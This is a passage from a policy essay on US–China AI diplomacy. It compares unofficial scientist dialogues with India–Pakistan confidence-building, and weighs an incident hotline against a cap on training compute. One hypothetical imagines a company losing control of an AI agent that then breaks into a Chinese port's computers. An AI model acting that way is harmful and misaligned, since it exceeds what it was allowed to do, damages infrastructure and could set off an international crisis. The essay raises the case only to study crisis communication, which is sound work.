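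It is similarly hard to tell whether unofficial dialogue influenced the agreement on military decisions. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi seem to have extended that principle. The dialogue that Hass and Edelman described had been running for about five years by 2024, so participants had plenty of time to raise the subject. But generals in both countries had their own reasons for not handing such decisions to a machine. As with Krepon's claim about the Stimson workshops, influence was possible, but the dates don't show that it happened.

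There is less sign of influence from the red lines. The United States and China have not announced a joint ban on any kind of AI system.

Unofficial dialogue has not displaced official talks so far. The scientists' first four meetings took place between 2023 and 2025, and the official dialogue restarted in 2026. During the two-year gap in official talks after the Geneva meeting, unofficial groups kept Americans and Chinese talking about AI, which fits the contact explanation. However, nobody has publicly identified anything that either government learned in that time only because of these groups.

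### Arguments for and against

Hass and Edelman stressed that sustained dialogue is important even while the United States and China compete. The former officials in Chow's article appealed more to American self-interest, arguing that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

That argument should appeal to Americans who distrust China, but China would learn about the United States too. The argument could also make the talks less useful, because the best insight would come from people who speak frankly, and participants will say less if they think the other side has come to gather intelligence.

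*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks before an emergency. The South Asian evidence supports this more for officials than for private groups. In May 2025 the Indian and Pakistani armies had a hotline to use, and no unofficial group is known to have helped. An unofficial dialogue on AI could still prepare for a crisis by working out what officials would need to tell each other.

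Chinese and American specialists differ in how hopeful they are about official cooperation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called its long-term prospects promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found only uncertain promise in the new channels. Lim and Kok list mistrust, competition and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles. According to a later Straits Times report, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

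These doubts concern official talks, but some apply to unofficial ones too. A scientist who explains how to test a model for dangerous abilities may reveal what the model can do. A government could also welcome the scientists' statements and then ignore them.

None of these works appears to draw on the India–Pakistan dialogues, though others may have. The Cold War is the more familiar comparison, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likened the new channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline. That comparison is encouraging because Washington and Moscow went on to limit their missiles. But India and Pakistan have had military hotlines for decades without limiting theirs, so a hotline is poor evidence that limits will follow.

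### Which patterns may carry over

So far the United States and China, like India and Pakistan, have agreed on communication but not on limits. A few months of official talks are too short a record to show that this pattern will last, but there is some independent evidence of what American leaders want. Trump does not want new guardrails to make the United States lose its lead, and Bessent has called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese leaders speak more favourably of common rules, but Wang did not commit China to giving anything up in remarks to Thornton and Friedman.

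The pledge on military decisions is a partial exception, because it would restrict what the armed forces may do. It is closer to India's no-first-use offer than to a limit on weapons, since each country could still build as many AI weapons as it liked, provided a human took part in the major decisions. No public text defines "major", and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

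Access to decision-makers was not enough in South Asia, as the CSIS group found with its risk reduction centres. Organisers of AI dialogues should therefore be cautious about counting a famous participant or a meeting with a minister as an achievement. They might do better to ask the minister's staff which of the dialogue's proposals officials had studied and what they thought was wrong with them.

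Adoption also had to wait for leaders to decide, as it already has with AI. Five days before the governments announced the incident channel, Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026), in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, reported that Trump would decide whether to approve it. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue itself began at Trump's direction.

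If leaders decide when an agreement is possible, an unofficial group can help by working out the details beforehand, as the Indian and Pakistani naval officers did with their rules for incidents at sea. American and Chinese officials now have a channel whose rules are unpublished and perhaps unwritten. Specialists who draft those rules in the next few months are more likely to be useful than they would have been in 2025, when officials had no dialogue in which to use their drafts.

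Organisers of unofficial dialogues on AI should also keep a dated list of what they proposed, which officials received it and how those officials responded. Almost nobody did this in South Asia, which is why people still argue over where the idea for missile-test warnings came from. If the details are sensitive, the organisers could place the list in an archive, to be opened after ten years.

### A hotline and a cap on training compute

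An unofficial group might propose an incident hotline, like the one the governments have agreed to set up, or a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Comparing the two shows why some measures are much easier to adopt than others.

Suppose that an American company loses control of an AI agent, which then starts breaking into the computers of a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing could easily take this for an American attack. For the hotline to help, five things would have to happen:

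1. The company notices the problem and tells the American government.
2. An American official decides that it is serious enough to report.
3. The official sends a message that says which system is involved, what it has done and how the company is trying to stop it.
4. The Chinese official who receives the message passes it to the people who would order a response.
5. Those people believe it, or at least ask questions before they act.

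An unofficial group could help with most of these steps. It could define a serious incident, write a standard message and run a practice exercise with former officials playing both governments, but it could not make a government send the message. India took two days to publicly acknowledge its stray missile in 2022, although the Indian and Pakistani armies had a hotline. The fifth step is the hardest, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack might also call it an accident. Technical evidence that Chinese engineers could check for themselves would help, and scientists from both countries could agree in advance on what it should contain.

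A compute cap would require each government to give up much more secrecy than the hotline, which requires some openness about embarrassing accidents. Inspectors could estimate the compute in a training run by multiplying the number of chips used, the operations each chip can do per second, the share of that speed achieved, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), would do roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

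The main difficulty in capping training compute is verification rather than measurement. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers whose models pass a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it does not stop anyone from training a larger model, and the developers are not hiding their work from a rival military. To enforce a cap, American and Chinese inspectors would each need to know what the other country's data centres were doing. A developer could also split one training run into several and call them separate models, or rent computers in a third country.

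The two governments would then disagree about how high to set the cap. If it were above anything Chinese companies could reach with their chips, it would bind only American companies, and Washington would give up its lead. If it were low enough to bind both, Beijing might think the Americans were trying to keep China behind. Washington could offer to sell China better chips in return, but those chips would make it easier for China to break the cap.

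American export rules already limit Chinese computing power without China's consent. Washington would need a strong reason to replace them with a limit that also applied to American companies. Pakistan's 1998 restraint proposal faced a similar problem.

A fixed cap would also weaken over time. Suppose better methods halve, every year, the compute needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a developer could stay under the original cap and build a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the governments signed. The governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would have to argue over it again each time.

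| Question | Incident hotline | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| What would each government give up? | Some secrecy about accidents | The freedom to train larger models |
| What would the other side need to check? | Whether a warning is true | Chips, their use and running times in every large data centre |
| Who else would have to cooperate? | Companies that notice incidents | Companies, and countries that rent out computers |
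| How fast would it go out of date? | Slowly, if the definition of an incident is broad | Probably within a few years, unless the governments revise it |
| What is the nearest India–Pakistan case? | Missile-test warnings, which the governments adopted | Ottawa's limits on short-range missiles, which they did not |
| Where does it stand in December 2026? | Agreed, with no public sign that it is working | Not among the measures the governments have announced |

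A dialogue could still study the cap. If leaders ever wanted one, perhaps after a serious accident, they would need an inspection method that both countries' engineers trusted, which would take years to develop. Sandia's visiting scholars did similar work for South Asia, where no leader ever asked for it. A funder should therefore treat the work as insurance and not expect it to be used.

### How AI differs from the South Asian case

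Private companies build the most advanced American AI, whereas India's and Pakistan's missiles belonged to their governments. This makes official agreements harder to carry out, because a government cannot report an incident that a company has hidden from it. But it also gives unofficial dialogues another way to have an effect, because a company engineer who learns a better safety test can persuade an employer to use it without waiting for a treaty. The retired generals in the India–Pakistan dialogues had no authority to make similar changes to their countries' missiles.

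Participants from companies have their own interests. A company that leads the field might support a rule that is expensive for smaller rivals to follow, and a company that is behind might support a pause. Organisers who want to know what a limit would cost need these participants, but they also need scientists with no stake in the answer.

Active scientists also take part in the AI dialogues, whereas Neemrana relied mostly on former officials. Scientists can tell whether a proposed test would work and keep the discussion up to date. They also share a technical language, which should help them avoid reciting official positions. But most have never run a ministry or commanded troops, so they are poor judges of what an army would accept. Hass and Edelman's dialogue, which former officials attend, might be a better place to find that out. Many Chinese scientists work at state universities and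 may feel less free than their Western colleagues to criticise their government's policy in public.

AI also changes much faster than missiles do. India and Pakistan took more than six years to turn their promise to warn each other of missile tests into an agreement, and the idea still made sense by then. A list of dangerous AI abilities could be out of date after six months. An unofficial group can revise such a list more easily than two governments can amend a treaty, so regular updating may be one of its more useful jobs. Because AI changes so quickly, proposals should also rely more on procedures, such as who calls whom, than on numbers.

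A single attack can end a year of diplomacy between India and Pakistan. The United States and China have no dispute like the one over Kashmir. Taiwan is the closest equivalent, and a war over it would be catastrophic, but the United States does not claim the island, and the two governments did not have to settle its future before they could discuss AI.

Trade is the more immediate threat to the AI talks. China's commerce ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, so a breakdown over tariffs could end both, a weakness similar to the Composite Dialogue's. In September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months. After the Shenzhen meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal were testing the relationship.

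The early evidence on official US–China contact is fairly reassuring. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computers, and Trump and Xi still met three days later. Official contact between India and Pakistan has often broken down over lesser disputes. If the US–China trade talks collapse, the unofficial AI dialogues will matter more, because they do not depend on a tariff truce.

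### Signs to watch

Much of the evidence missing for South Asia would be easy to collect for AI as events happen, so observers would not have to wait thirty years for archives to open.

**Unofficial dialogue may be displacing official talks if:**

- officials postpone a round and tell Congress or reporters that scientists are already dealing with the subject;
- a topic such as loss of control over AI disappears from the official agenda soon after an unofficial group takes it up;
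- one government keeps sending officials to unofficial meetings while it refuses official ones.

For the last sign, the government to watch is the one that refuses official talks. Pakistan sent officials to the unofficial meetings because India would not meet them officially. If both governments stop official talks and say tariffs are the reason, the unofficial meetings are not the cause.

**It is probably preserving useful contact if:**

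- the groups go on meeting within weeks of a serious quarrel, such as new chip controls or a cancelled summit;
- participants brief officials in both capitals, and not only in Washington;
- someone can name a mistake that a briefing corrected, such as a false belief about who controlled a system that caused damage.

Meetings by themselves are weak evidence, as Chaophraya's early rounds showed. Funding is also worth checking, because the naval officers' talks once stopped for lack of money.

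**It may be preparing an agreement if:**

- the governments publish a definition of an incident, or a message format, that closely follows an earlier unofficial draft;
- officials test the channel and invite people from the dialogues to help design the exercise;
- a leader says in advance that some limit would be acceptable, and the armed forces and main companies do not object;
- the governments pay for joint work on inspecting data centres.

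The first two would show progress on communication, which South Asian experience suggests is easier to achieve than limits. Only the last two would suggest movement towards a limit. Another statement from eminent scientists asking for red lines would add little, because scientists have been asking for them since 2024 and the governments already know this.
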